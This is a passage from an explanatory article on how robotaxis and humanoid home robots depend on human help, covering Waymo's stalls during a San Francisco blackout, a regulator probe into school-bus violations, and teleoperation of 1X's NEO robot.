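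Both have a point. One person cannot drive 43 cars at once, so the cars must handle almost all of their encounters with pedestrians alone. But they rely on people in the most confusing situations, and many of these can arise at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but some first sent requests for human confirmation. The requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions while they waited. The cause differed from that of the freezing Trautman and Krause described, but the cars still responded to uncertainty by stopping.

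In other failures, the car moves when it should wait. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 the US road-safety regulator began to examine whether Waymo had properly fixed a fault that let its cars pass school buses with flashing red lights. The cars sometimes slowed or stopped first and then drove on. In Austin, one did so while a pupil was crossing. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The regulator has not yet determined the cause. In January it opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

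Some people are also still hostile to robots. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire. A car can detect people standing around it, but it cannot always escape to a safer place as the mall robot did.

Humanoid robots have much less experience with the public. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an industry estimate that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025 and only a few thousand of them were doing work. The best-documented site is a warehouse in Georgia, where Agility Robotics' robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic containers since 2024. That job requires little understanding of people. Neither Agility nor its competitors publish the share of tasks that need human help, so outsiders cannot tell how independent the robots are.

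Home robots depend on people more visibly. 1X sells NEO, a humanoid for household chores, for $20,000 or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota* that the first deliveries to American homes were planned for late 2026 and that the robot would not be fully autonomous at first. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. A rival, Voxel, is due in 2028 at the earliest, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

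NEO has sensitive hands that can control their grip, but Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores. When a human operator controls the robot, they have to work out what the household wants, much as the operator did in the Japanese mall. They can also see into the customer's home, which has raised privacy concerns.
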